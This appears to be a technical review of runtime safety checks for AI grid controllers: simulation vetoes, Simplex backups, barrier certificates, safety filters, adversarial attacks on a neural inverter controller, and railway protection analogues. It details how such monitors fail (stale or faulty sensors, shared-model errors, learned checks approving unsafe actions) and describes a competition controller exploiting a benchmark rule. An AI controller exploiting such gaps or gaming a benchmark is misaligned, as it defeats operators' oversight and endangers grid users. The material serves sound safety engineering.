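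The results don't support Malik's further claims that the check guarantees every action is feasible and prevents catastrophic failures. With the check in place, the plain policy's peak loading still averaged 14 percent above the limit, and the average run ended before the 200 steps were up. One reason is that the forced outage can overload a line before the controller acts, which a check on its actions cannot undo. Another is that the check looked only one step ahead. Malik acknowledges that overloads that build up over several steps would need a longer simulation.

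The check also could not make up for a poor controller. In runs without forced outages, a controller that chose at random among actions that passed the check lasted 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for the learned policy without the check.

On a larger grid not used in training, every version of the controller survived all 200 steps, including the learned policy without a check, so this test cannot show that the check prevents failures. The learned policy's peak loading was slightly higher with the check (0.91) than without it (0.88), but Malik's default was five runs per result, which is too few to tell whether a difference of that size is meaningful.

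The paper gives the loading limit as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and still contains a note about replacing the figures. More importantly, the check made its predictions with the same simulator that then determined the outcome. A check on a real grid would have to work with late readings and an imperfect model, as in the example where 68 MW was really 75. The benefit Malik measured is therefore probably close to the most this check could achieve.

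### When doing nothing is unsafe

Malik's appendix describes the simplest response to a vetoed action, which is to do nothing for that step, while the main text describes a search for the closest safe action. Doing nothing is sensible when the grid is calm, and according to de Mol and colleagues, most of the successful L2RPN entries act only when the grid is in danger. But an unsafe proposal is most likely when the grid is already in danger, and then doing nothing can be the worse choice.

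Suppose a storm has disconnected a line and left line A carrying 112 MW against its limit of 100 MW. The AI controller proposes a switch that would bring A down to 104 MW. Because the predicted loading is 1.04, the check follows its rule, vetoes the action and does nothing, so A stays at 112 MW. The veto makes the failure more severe, because in Grid2Op a line that stays above its limit for three steps disconnects and its flow moves to the remaining lines.

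A better rule also simulates doing nothing and accepts a proposed action that leaves the grid clearly better off by comparison, even if one line remains over its limit. The comparison should cover more than the highest loading, because an action could lower the worst overload and create three new ones. Krame Kadurha and colleagues add up the overloads on all lines, with extra weight on lines that are close to disconnecting. If no action improves on doing nothing and the grid is heading for a serious overload, their controller looks for any action that at least keeps the grid running through the simulated period.

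The same researchers found that doing nothing can be a poor fallback. Of 764 simulated weeks on the 118-substation grid, a controller that never acted completed 152, or about 20 percent, while their full controller completed 706.

Groeneveld and colleagues studied one highly congested day on part of the Dutch high-voltage grid, run by TenneT. In the default topology, losing a single element would have overloaded some line in most hours of the day, and the worst loading in the evening was about 142 percent. Every plan that removed these overloads kept the grid out of its default topology for the whole day. The overloads would have occurred only after a fault, so doing nothing would not by itself have caused a blackout. But a check that responded to each veto by returning to the default topology would have left the grid insecure for hours.

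### A competition entry without a learned rule

Much of the performance that people might credit to the AI in these designs comes from the simulation check. The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, part of the L2RPN series, has no learned decision rule. It proposes actions using the line-outage formula, a library of substation settings and a conventional optimizer. It then simulates their effects over the next ten minutes with a full AC model and chooses the best. In the final test it completed 189 of 208 weeks. In the earlier validation phase, 99 percent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, well within the five-minute step.

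The researchers had tried adding machine learning in several places. A learned program that proposed extra actions brought no measurable gain, and one that ranked the candidates only matched their hand-designed ranking. A learned policy that chose actions without comparing simulations performed worse after training than before. These results cover particular models on one grid, but they show that a combined system's score is weak evidence of how well its learned part works.

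The researchers also tested the controller on the same 764 weeks with individual parts switched off, one at a time. One part simulates up to 40 minutes ahead when a line is already overloaded and the chosen action looks unlikely to last. Without it, the controller completed 688 weeks instead of 706. It failed in 34 weeks that the full controller completed, and completed 16 that the full controller failed. This is modest evidence for looking further ahead than Malik's single step, although it comes from conventional software rather than a learned controller.

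Part of the high score came from a quirk of the benchmark. The challenge simulates an attacker that disconnects lines in three regions, but the attacker cancels an attack on a region if any line it could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever the loading allowed. When the researchers stopped it from disconnecting these lines, the number of attacks rose from 62 to 2,378, and the number of completed weeks fell from 706 to 679.

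The paper describes this openly and warns that a more flexible attacker could exploit the missing lines. On a real grid, disconnecting healthy lines would remove spare capacity without preventing lightning strikes. The controller also disconnected these lines without simulating the result first, so the simulation check did not cover the action that depended most on the benchmark's rules.

### GridOptions and voltage control in Jiangsu

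TenneT uses simulation checks in practice. Its GridOptions tool, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe, recommends ways to relieve congestion on part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. It is designed for the evening before, when operators review the next day's forecasts, and it works in stages:

1. A fast DC model calculates the loading for every topology under consideration, both with all equipment in service and after single failures.
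2. The tool discards topologies that would overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours.
3. It combines the rest into plans for the whole day and picks out about 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
4. The software that TenneT already uses for its operations recalculates those plans with a full AC model, including the N-1 test.
5. An operator compares the results and chooses a plan, or none.

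The tool separates fast screening from slower verification, which uses a model that operators already trust. TenneT simplified the process further for the first deployment, because a new set of plans every day took too long to calculate and was too much for operators to absorb. Instead, the tool ran the AC check each day on a fixed shortlist of plans, which was to be updated about once a month.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. They don't compare outages with and without the tool. They note that day-ahead data usually contain errors and propose retesting the plans on live readings, which would address the problem of the 68 MW reading.

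*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) counts GridOptions among the first AI-based decision tools in a control room. But the version Viebahn and colleagues describe uses search and optimization, and they list machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. GridOptions is therefore better evidence for checking proposals by simulation than for the safety of learned controllers.

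As a learned alternative for the same part of the grid, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, trained agents on 50 days of TenneT's historical data. The agents always found a plan that met the N-1 test on 31 other days from the same period, but succeeded more than 75 percent of the time on 181 later days, so performance dropped as conditions moved away from the training data. The N-1 test at least reveals such failures the evening before, while there is still time for other remedies, such as paying power stations to change their output. All of these results rest on the DC model.

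A check that rejects bad plans will still miss a good one that nobody proposed. On the congested Dutch day, Groeneveld and colleagues compared an evolutionary search, which improves plans by repeated mutation and selection, with an exact method that covers every permitted plan. The evolutionary search found no plan free of N-1 overloads, but the exact method found some, including one that changed the topology only once. An operator who had only the evolutionary search's results might have concluded that switching could not solve the problem and paid for a more expensive remedy.

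Operators also object to plans for reasons that a loading test does not cover. Researchers at TenneT and the grid company Elia showed proposed topologies to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, turned the answers into rules that software can apply. The German research project *InnOpTEM* found that operators still had to check faults on busbars, short-circuit currents and power shifting into lower-voltage networks. Each of these can make a plan unsafe even if every high-voltage line stays within its limit.

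*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) includes an interactive demonstration that divides the work similarly, but uses a learned agent. When a line is overloaded, the agent searches for remedies and ranks them, taking N-1 results into account. The operator can simulate each suggestion before choosing one.

State Grid Jiangsu, which runs the grid in a province on China's east coast, has brought a learned controller closer to live operation. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Grid Mind, a framework for learned voltage control to which the company's staff contributed ideas. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* then reported a prototype in the company's control centre that exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system,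 the operators' main software. The prototype's agents kept voltages within range, reduced losses, and took less than 20 milliseconds to produce an action.

The researchers tested the agents on snapshots of the real grid, which provides stronger evidence than a standard test grid would. But a connection to the control centre does not show that the agents' commands reached equipment without a person approving them. The agents had also learned to keep lines within their limits, but they can still break those limits in an unfamiliar situation, and only a separate runtime check can then stop the command. For voltage control, that check needs an AC model, because the DC approximation assumes that all voltages are at their nominal values.

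### When the check is itself an AI model

A full AC calculation for every possible failure can take too long, and Malik suggests that real grids might need a faster substitute for the simulator. One option is a neural network trained on many past power-flow calculations, which can estimate the loadings almost at once. Georgia Tech's GridLogic uses an AI model as the check.

A learned check is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an AI controller is also most likely to propose something dangerous. If both were trained on the same simulator, they may share its errors, which is a kind of common-cause failure.

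The harm a learned check's mistakes can do depends on what the check is allowed to decide. If it only removes actions from a list, and a physics-based calculation tests the rest, the operator loses some good options. If it can approve an action by itself, a single wrong estimate can cause an overload on the grid. The first arrangement is safer and still saves most of the computing time. With 2,000 candidate actions, a learned check could discard 1,990 and leave ten for the full N-1 calculation, much as Hassouna and colleagues' agent does with its ranking.

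Developers can measure the weakness by running the learned check and the full calculation on the same actions and finding what share of the unsafe ones the learned check accepts. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness, because if 1 percent of proposals are unsafe, a check that accepts everything is still 99 percent accurate.

### Several operators acting at once

Even a perfect power-flow model can give the wrong answer if somebody else changes the grid at the same time. Suppose a line between two companies' networks has a limit of 100 MW and carries 80 MW. One company's AI controller proposes an action that would add 15 MW, and the check gives a predicted load of 95 MW. The other company's controller proposes one that would add 12 MW, and its check gives 92 MW. Both actions pass, and together they put 107 MW on the line. Each check correctly calculated the effect of its own action but didn't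 include any other changes to the grid.

The companies could take turns, each waiting to run its check until the other's action appears in the readings. This is slow, possibly too slow to deal with an overload. They could also divide the spare capacity in advance. If each may use only 10 of the 20 spare megawatts, the check would reject both actions, but it would also reject a 15 MW action on a day when the other company does nothing.

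A third approach is to test the actions together. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller finds the best action in each region, then adds them one at a time and keeps each addition only if the simulated result for the whole grid improves. In De Mol and colleagues' design, regional agents propose actions and a coordinator chooses one. A coordinator with fixed rules worked well on a five-substation grid but did worse than a learned one on the 14-substation grid. Both designs depend on one program that has data from the whole grid and can overrule every region, which companies running separate regions may not allow.

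In RAND's simulations, grid performance slipped as more operators used AI and the others struggled to respond, which suggests that people's reactions also matter. A power-flow check predicts how electricity will redistribute after an action, but not how a neighbouring operator will respond. An action that passes every loading test could therefore still prompt a neighbour to make a mistake. Testing for this would require simulating the other operators, whether people or programs, as well as the lines between them.

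## Handing control to a simpler backup controller

A power-flow check predicts the state the grid will settle into, and in most of the designs above it has minutes to do so. A solar inverter, which converts a panel's direct current into alternating current, may need a new command every few milliseconds. At that speed, vetoing a command is useful only if a backup controller can immediately supply another.

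The usual design is the Simplex architecture, in which decision logic switches control between the AI controller and a verified backup. Engineers developed it in the 1990s so they could upgrade conventional control software on a running system without trusting the new version. It doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it also suits neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for learned controllers, because realistic ones can't yet be completely verified.

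Control engineers call runtime checks of this kind runtime assurance. One advantage, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), is that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller. For example, a company could retrain its AI every week and keep the same proof.

### The recoverable region

A system can still be within its limits when it is already certain to break them. A car that is 50 metres from a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared can stop in time from any speed up to about 102 kilometres an hour. At 110, braking can no longer prevent the crash, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

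The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. The decision logic has to hand over control while the system is still inside it. Formally, let *x* be the state of the system (for the car, its distance from the wall and its speed) and *A* the set of allowed states. Let *φ*(*t*; *x*) be the state after time *t* if the system starts at *x* with the backup in control. The recoverable region is then

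*R* = {*x* : *φ*(*t*; *x*) is in *A* for all *t* ≥ 0}.

Nobody can simulate every starting state forever, so engineers look for a barrier certificate. This is a function *h* that assigns a number to each state, with negative numbers for all unsafe states. If the number cannot fall below zero while the backup is in control, a system that starts above zero never becomes unsafe. The function has to meet two conditions:

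- *h*(*x*) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- ∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *b*(*x*)) + *σ*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0 wherever *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

Here *b*(*x*) is the backup's command and *f* is the resulting rate of change of the state, so the first term in the second condition is the rate at which *h* changes. The function *σ* increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero, so *h* may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

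For a car at distance *d* and speed *v* with maximum braking *a*, a suitable function is *h* = 2*ad* − *v*². At 50 metres, with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, *h* is 800 − *v*², which is negative above 28.3 metres per second (102 kilometres an hour). Under full braking, 2*ad* and *v*² shrink at the same rate, so *h* stays constant and the second condition holds.

Finding *h* for electrical equipment is much harder. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods. One uses optimization to search for a suitable polynomial, which works only if polynomials also describe the equipment's behaviour. The other trains a neural network as a candidate for *h*, then uses a solver to look for states where the network breaks the conditions. The solver check is essential because, as *Formal Verification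 of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out, a barrier function without formal verification gives no guarantee of correctness.

If engineers cannot find a large enough *h*, the decision logic can simulate the backup during operation. It accepts the AI's command only if the backup could then keep the system within the limits and bring it to a small region already known to be safe. A one-step power-flow check tests only the next state, not whether the backup could return the system to that region.

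### When to switch

In an invented example, an AI controls the voltage of a small network and must keep it within 5 percent of its nominal value. The decision logic checks the voltage at regular intervals, and the AI can move it by at most 0.8 percent between checks. The backup always brings the voltage back, but the deviation may first grow by another 0.5 percent. The logic therefore has to switch to the backup when the deviation reaches 5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 3.7 percent.

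If the measured deviation is 3.6 percent, the AI stays in control, and the deviation could reach 4.4 percent by the next check. The backup then takes over, and its overshoot brings the deviation to 4.9 percent, just within the limit. If the threshold were 4.2 percent, a reading of 4.1 percent could rise to 4.9 percent by the next check and 5.4 percent after the overshoot, which is over the limit.

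Delay and sensor error lower the threshold. If a reading is half an interval old, the voltage may already have moved by another 0.4 percent. A slow switch has the same effect as an old reading. If *L* is the limit, *r* the fastest rate at which the AI can move the voltage, *τ* the time between checks, *δ* the total delay, *o* the overshoot and *e* the largest sensor error, then

threshold = *L* − *r*(*τ* + *δ*) − *o* − *e*.

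| Readings | Calculation | Switch at |
|---|---|---|
| Current and exact | 5 − 0.8 − 0.5 | 3.7% |
| Half an interval old | 5 − 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 | 3.3% |
| Half an interval old, up to 0.3% too low | 5 − 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 | 3.0% |
| A full interval old, up to 0.3% too low | 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 | 2.6% |

In the last row, the AI may use little more than half of the permitted range.

All four thresholds are set for an AI that pushes the voltage the wrong way as fast as it can. The logic can be less strict if it can predict what a particular command will do. With up-to-date and exact readings, it can accept any command that leaves the deviation at 4.5 percent or less at the next check. If the deviation is now 4.0 percent, it would allow a command that adds 0.3 percentage points but hand over to the backup if the command would add 0.8.

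### The switching algorithm

The method that Damare and colleagues developed makes this kind of prediction with the barrier certificate. At each interval, the decision logic goes through these steps:

1. It takes the current state *x* and the AI's proposed command *u*.
2. It predicts the value of *h* one interval ahead if the equipment carries out *u*. The prediction, *ĥ*, is a Taylor approximation, which extrapolates from the current value of *h*, its rate of change, the rate at which that rate is changing, and so on.
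3. It subtracts *λ*, the largest error the approximation can have.
4. If *ĥ* − *λ* ≤ 0, it hands control to the backup. It also does so if the state is close enough to the edge of its allowed range to leave it within one interval, because *λ* is valid only inside that range.
5. Otherwise it passes *u* to the equipment.

While the backup is in control, the logic uses a different test to decide when to return control to the AI. The test requires that *h* ≥ *mη*|*ḣ*|, where *η* is the length of an interval, *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* is changing and *m* is a number greater than 1 that the engineers choose. This means *h* would stay above zero for at least *m* intervals even if it fell at its present rate. The state must also be far enough inside its allowed range to remain there for *m* intervals.

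Damare and colleagues describe the return test as a heuristic that does not affect safety. But the return test uses only the state, so the AI's first command after the return skips the switch-over test. Applying the switch-over test to that command as well would be safer.

The gap between the two tests prevents control from flipping back and forth. In the voltage example, an AI that regained control at 3.6 percent could lose it again at the next check. If it had to wait until the deviation fell to 2.0 percent, it would keep control for at least three intervals, even if it raised the deviation as fast as it could (to 2.8, 3.6, then 4.4 percent). Some designs leave the backup in control until a person resets the system.

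### Adjusting the command

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and changes its command as little as possible. At each interval it looks for the command *u* that minimizes |*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>|² while satisfying *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0. Here *u*<sub>AI</sub> is the AI's command, and *α* plays the same role as *σ* did for the backup. If the AI's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

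In the voltage example, if the deviation is 4.0 percent and the AI tries to add 0.8, a filter would cut the increase to 0.5 and leave the AI in charge. For a car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with *α*(*h*) equal to *h*, the condition limits acceleration to *h*/(2*v*) − *a*. At that speed, the AI may still accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared when the wall is 50 metres away. It has to brake at 2 or more at 40 metres, 6 or more at 30 metres, and the full 8 at 25 metres. A Simplex design would not restrict the AI until shortly before the 25-metre mark, and would then brake as hard as possible.

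Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out equipment and make passengers uncomfortable, and that a filter avoids this by intervening gradually. But a filter needs more computing power, and the designer has to prove that every state in the safe region has at least one permitted command that meets the condition, because otherwise the filter could reach a state where it has nothing to send.

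### Attacks on a simulated microgrid

In 2022, Damare and colleagues tested Simplex with an AI controller on a simulated microgrid, a small network with its own generators that can run with or without the main grid. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the voltage of a solar inverter. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage in proportion to the power the inverter supplies. The voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts, and the decision logic checked it every 3.2 milliseconds.

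The team used RTDS, an industry simulator that models a power system in real time. The backup and the decision logic ran inside the simulator, while the neural network ran on a PC off campus. A round trip to the PC took 4.34 milliseconds, so each of the network's commands arrived one interval late.

Under ordinary conditions, the neural controller brought the voltage close to its target in 29 to 34 percent less time than the backup. This was over 100 runs in each of three configurations, and the decision logic never switched to the backup. To see how early the logic would switch, the team replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The logic switched after 127.4 intervals on average. Without it, the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2 intervals, about nine milliseconds later, so this switching rule was not very cautious.

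The team then attacked the neural network with an algorithm that started from 100,000 states in each configuration and searched for small changes that would make the network issue an unsafe command.

| | Solar, connected to the main grid | Solar and diesel, islanded | Solar, diesel and battery, islanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks found | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Voltage violations without Simplex | 8 | 6 | 5 |
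| Voltage violations with Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average intervals under backup control, *m* = 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Average intervals under backup control, *m* = 4 | 16 | 17 | 19 |

Simplex prevented all 19 violations, and the backup was in control for only about 20 to 60 milliseconds each time. Testing alone is weak evidence of safety because it can easily miss rare failures. Even in the worst configuration, only 0.008 percent of the starting states led to a successful attack, so a few hundred ordinary test runs would probably have missed the problem.

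The researchers also retrained the network while the backup was in control. The retrained network withstood all the earlier attacks when *m* was 3 or 4, but some still worked when *m* was 2. The researchers retested it only on attacks encountered during retraining, so new ones might still succeed.

The violations were voltage deviations at one inverter in ten-second simulations, and the experiment doesn't show how many customers would have lost power. The battery never switched between charging and discharging because the method couldn't yet handle equipment whose behaviour changes abruptly. A later paper in *IEEE Access* extends the method to such equipment and to approximate models (cited in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026).

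### An unverified backup

Verifying the backup in advance is often the hardest part of Simplex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that step with more checking during operation. In their design, the system always has a complete escape plan in storage:

1. The AI proposes its next command.
2. The backup works out a sequence of commands that begins with the AI's and should end in a condition the system can stay in indefinitely.
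3. The decision logic simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the logic stores it in place of the old plan and carries out the first command.
4. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the logic continues with the old plan.

The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, even if both the AI and the backup are faulty. The proof assumes correct decision logic and an accurate model.

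The main test simulated F-16 fighter jets flying towards the centre of a circle. The main controller was an ordinary autopilot that ignored the other aircraft. The backup was a set of neural networks designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks had to deal with three, two of the aircraft came within 53 metres of each other. With the stored plans, all three stayed at least 488 metres apart, more than the required 457. The method also kept 15 aircraft just over the required distance apart.

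In a test with four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own, but they kept the aircraft at least 1,628 metres apart. The new design let the aircraft come within 488 metres of each other, so it interfered less with their direct routes.

On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds on a single processor, but the controllers made a new choice every two seconds. The system would stay safe by following its old plan, but the AI would rarely be in control. Sensor noise adds to the problem because the logic has to simulate every state that fits the readings, and the range of possible outcomes widens with each step of the plan.

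Each plan must also end in a safe state. A car can stop at the side of the road, and an aircraft can fly in circles. An inverter might return to a fixed setting under droop control, but someone would first have to prove that this setting was stable. For a grid, Black-Box Simplex reduces advance verification but may not remove it.

### Caution and performance

A switching rule can be safe and still prevent the AI from controlling the system most of the time. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give two small counterexamples to common rules. One rule lets the main controller continue as long as the next state is within limits, but the backup may be unable to recover from that state. In the voltage example, 4.9 percent is within the limit, but the backup's overshoot would take it to 5.4 percent. Checking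 a fixed number of steps further ahead only postpones the problem.

The other rule keeps the system inside the recoverable region. It is safe, but it can forbid harmless actions. For example, it would forbid the AI from taking the voltage to 4.6 percent for one interval, even if the AI would bring it straight back, because the backup could not have recovered from 4.6 percent.

Miller and colleagues therefore trained the switching rule itself by reinforcement learning. The rule received a reward for each step that used the untrusted controller and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. They proved that the highest-scoring rule is safe if a safe rule exists and the penalty is at least *r*<sub>max</sub> / (*γ*<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − *γ*)). *r*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for one step, *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and *n* is the number of possible states.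 In practice they replaced *n* with the number of steps in a run. For a car following another car, with *γ* at 0.995 and runs of 150 steps, the penalty comes to about 424 times the reward for one step.

The learned rule was compared with a reachability rule, which calculates every state the untrusted controller could reach within a set time and switches to the backup if any of them is unsafe. The untrusted controllers were conventional software, so the switching rule was the only learned part. The figures are averages over 100 simulated runs, in which neither rule caused a safety violation.

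| Scenario | Time under the untrusted controller, reachability rule | Time under the untrusted controller, learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following a leader on a curved path | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 53.8% | 46.8% |

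The learned rule gave the untrusted controller much more time in control in three scenarios and less in the other two. In a separate test with three versions of the car-following scenario, the reachability rule failed in one, while the learned rule was safe in all three.

This is good evidence that common switching rules can be too cautious, but weaker evidence for using a learned rule on a grid. The proof applies to the highest-scoring rule, which training is not guaranteed to find. The researchers chose the best-performing rule among those that had passed their tests, so the evidence for its safety comes from those tests, not the proof. The rule also learned how one untrusted controller behaves. Letting the voltage reach 4.6 percent is harmless only if the AI then brings it back, and engineers use Simplex because they can't rely on the AI to do that.

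Needless takeovers can also make a system less safe, because operators may respond by turning the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which is conventional software, ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. One pilot indicated that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

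### Limits of the guarantee

A Simplex proof applies to a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid if the real system differs significantly from that model. In the microgrid experiments, voltages in the model used for the proof and in the more detailed simulator differed by at most 0.08 percent when the microgrid was connected to the main grid. In the dummy-controller test, the decision logic switched controllers at 0.46 percent below the limit, which left room for that error, but the proof did not account for it. Each configuration also had its own barrier certificate, so on a real microgrid the decision logic would have to detect that a generator had disconnected and change to the right certificate.

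The proof also assumes that the decision logic receives the true state of the equipment. The sensor-error term in the voltage example covers a small, known error but not a broken sensor. If the sensor reports a deviation of 1 percent when the real one is 6 percent, the logic leaves the AI in control. A working backup may not help either if it relies on the same measurements. Damare and colleagues gave their neural network and their droop controller the same two current measurements, so a common-cause failure could affect both.

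Repeated switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. For example, two controllers might each let a disturbance double before cutting it to a quarter of that peak. Either one alone halves the disturbance in each cycle. But if the logic switches controllers every time the disturbance has doubled, the disturbance grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), stability is a design requirement, and the logic returns control to the main controller only when the system is both safe and stable. Requiring a minimum time under backup control also helps. The logic cannot impose a similar wait before switching to the backup, because the system might leave the recoverable region in the meantime.

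These problems are harder on a large network. In the microgrid experiments, the polynomial used as the barrier certificate had 41 terms with one local power source, 67 with two and 92 with three. A regional grid may have thousands of sources, and methods that calculate a safe region in advance generally don't scale to that size. It's also unclear what the backup for a whole grid would do. The congestion studies found that leaving the grid alone or returning it to its default topology can be unsafe.

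Engineers can instead give each device its own backup. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) describes this as attractive for solar inverters and batteries because grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller, and manufacturers may refuse to disclose how theirs work. A safety filter could limit a device's commands without access to its software. The roadmap's open problems include finding the minimum information that the local grid operator and the companies that manage groups of devices must exchange to keep the grid safe.

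When devices have separate backups, engineers must also account for how the devices interact. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a distributed version of Simplex in which each controller has its own local protection, and calls the resulting safety problem substantially harder. For example, a lightning strike could push hundreds of inverters past their switching thresholds at once. Each backup might be safe by itself, but engineers would have to show that the network remains stable when all the backups take over together.

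No hardware or field test of Simplex with an AI controller on a power grid appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, although companies may have run unreported tests. Malik's 2026 experiments tested a shield rather than a full backup controller, and they ran entirely on ordinary computers. The evidence that a backup can prevent an AI controller's failures on a grid therefore still comes from simulation.

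## Independent safety logic in railways and traffic signals

Railways have used separate equipment for driving and protection in daily service for decades. One set drives the train, and a second, simpler set can stop it whatever the first one commands. The second set is almost entirely conventional, so an AI driver would be a new component in an established system.

### Driving, protection and routes

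Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train, controlling acceleration, coasting, braking and stops at platforms. Automatic train protection (ATP) calculates the highest safe speed from the train's position and the state of the track ahead, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. Interlocking is the trackside logic that controls points and signals and blocks any route that conflicts with one already set.

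A Finnish trial in early 2026 used this division on a main line. Higgins (2026), in *Siemens delivers first Nordic ATO over ETCS mainline trial in Finland*, reports that ATO stopped a train to within 30 to 80 centimetres of its target from speeds up to 100 kilometres an hour. The European Train Control System (ETCS), Europe's standard protection system, supervised the train's movement throughout. If ATO had misjudged a stop by several metres, passengers might have had to walk further, but ETCS would still have enforced its limits.

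When a dispatcher or a program requests a route, the interlocking goes through a fixed sequence:

1. It checks that every section of track on the route is vacant.
2. It checks that no conflicting route is in use.
3. It moves the points, locks them and confirms their position.
4. It clears the signal, or lets the protection system extend the train's permission to move.
5. It keeps the route locked until the train has passed or a safe cancellation procedure is complete.

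Many interlockings run these checks on three computers and act only on a result that at least two of them share, an arrangement called two-out-of-three voting. If one computer's result differs, the interlocking uses the result from the other two and trains keep running. If the results from the remaining two later differ, the interlocking withholds permission to move.

If each of the three computers gives a wrong result with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With *p* at one in 1,000, that is about three in a million. A common-cause failure, such as a shared software error, invalidates the calculation.

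A train under continuous automatic train protection (ATP) needs up-to-date permission to keep moving, so if the radio link or a computer fails, the train eventually brakes to a stop, which is its usual safe state. ATP therefore resembles a Simplex design whose backup controller can only apply the brakes.

### The braking curve

ATP has to brake while the train can still stop in time. The stopping distance is

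*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the time before the brakes take effect and *a* the braking rate. At 40 metres per second (144 kilometres an hour), with *t* at 2 seconds and *a* at 0.7 metres per second squared, the train covers 80 metres before it starts to slow and another 1,143 while braking. It needs about 1,223 metres in all.

Solving the same equation for speed gives the highest speed that ATP can permit at each distance from the stopping point:

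*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

| Distance to the stopping point | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1,223 m | 40.0 m/s (144 km/h) |
| 1,000 m | 36.0 m/s (130 km/h) |
| 795 m | 32.0 m/s (115 km/h) |
| 500 m | 25.1 m/s (90 km/h) |
| 100 m | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) |

Suppose a train is 1,000 metres from the stopping point and travelling at 30 metres per second when an AI driver wrongly requests 40. ATP compares the train's actual speed with the curve, so it doesn't need to examine the request. The train accelerates at 0.3 metres per second squared, while the permitted speed falls as the distance shrinks. After 6.6 seconds, the train reaches the permitted speed of 32 metres per second with 795 metres left, and ATP cuts the motors and applies the brakes. Without ATP, the train would have passed the stopping point at about 139 kilometres an hour.

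The simple formula slightly underestimates the stopping distance here because it assumes that the speed stays constant until the brakes take effect. If the motors kept accelerating the train for those two seconds, it would pass the stopping point at 23 kilometres an hour and overrun it by about 28 metres. A real system must allow for this and leave a margin between the stopping point and whatever lies beyond it.

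The braking rate matters more. If slippery rails limit braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 40 metres per second needs 1,680 metres to stop, 457 metres more than the distance calculated for the curve. Engineers can choose a cautious rate, but trains must then run further apart, so the line carries fewer of them.

### The Fort Totten collision

The braking curve also depends on the location of the next train. On 22 June 2009, the protection system on Washington's Metrorail failed to detect a train near Fort Totten station, and another train ran into it. The official US investigation report, the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), traced the collision, which did not involve AI, to a faulty track circuit.

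A track circuit sends a signal through the rails from a transmitter to a receiver. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and keep the signal from reaching the receiver, so the system treats a missing signal as a train. A broken wire or failed transmitter also stops the signal, which makes most faults safe. At Fort Totten, however, the electronics produced an unwanted signal, which the investigators call parasitic oscillation. It resembled the real signal closely enough that the section appeared vacant with a train in it.

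Train 214 was close behind another train when it entered the faulty section. The NTSB explains that the control system should have sent train 214 speeds that kept it a safe distance from the train ahead, but stopped sending commands because it no longer detected train 214. The operator's console showed an authorized speed of zero, and the default to braking stopped the train where the protection system could not detect it.

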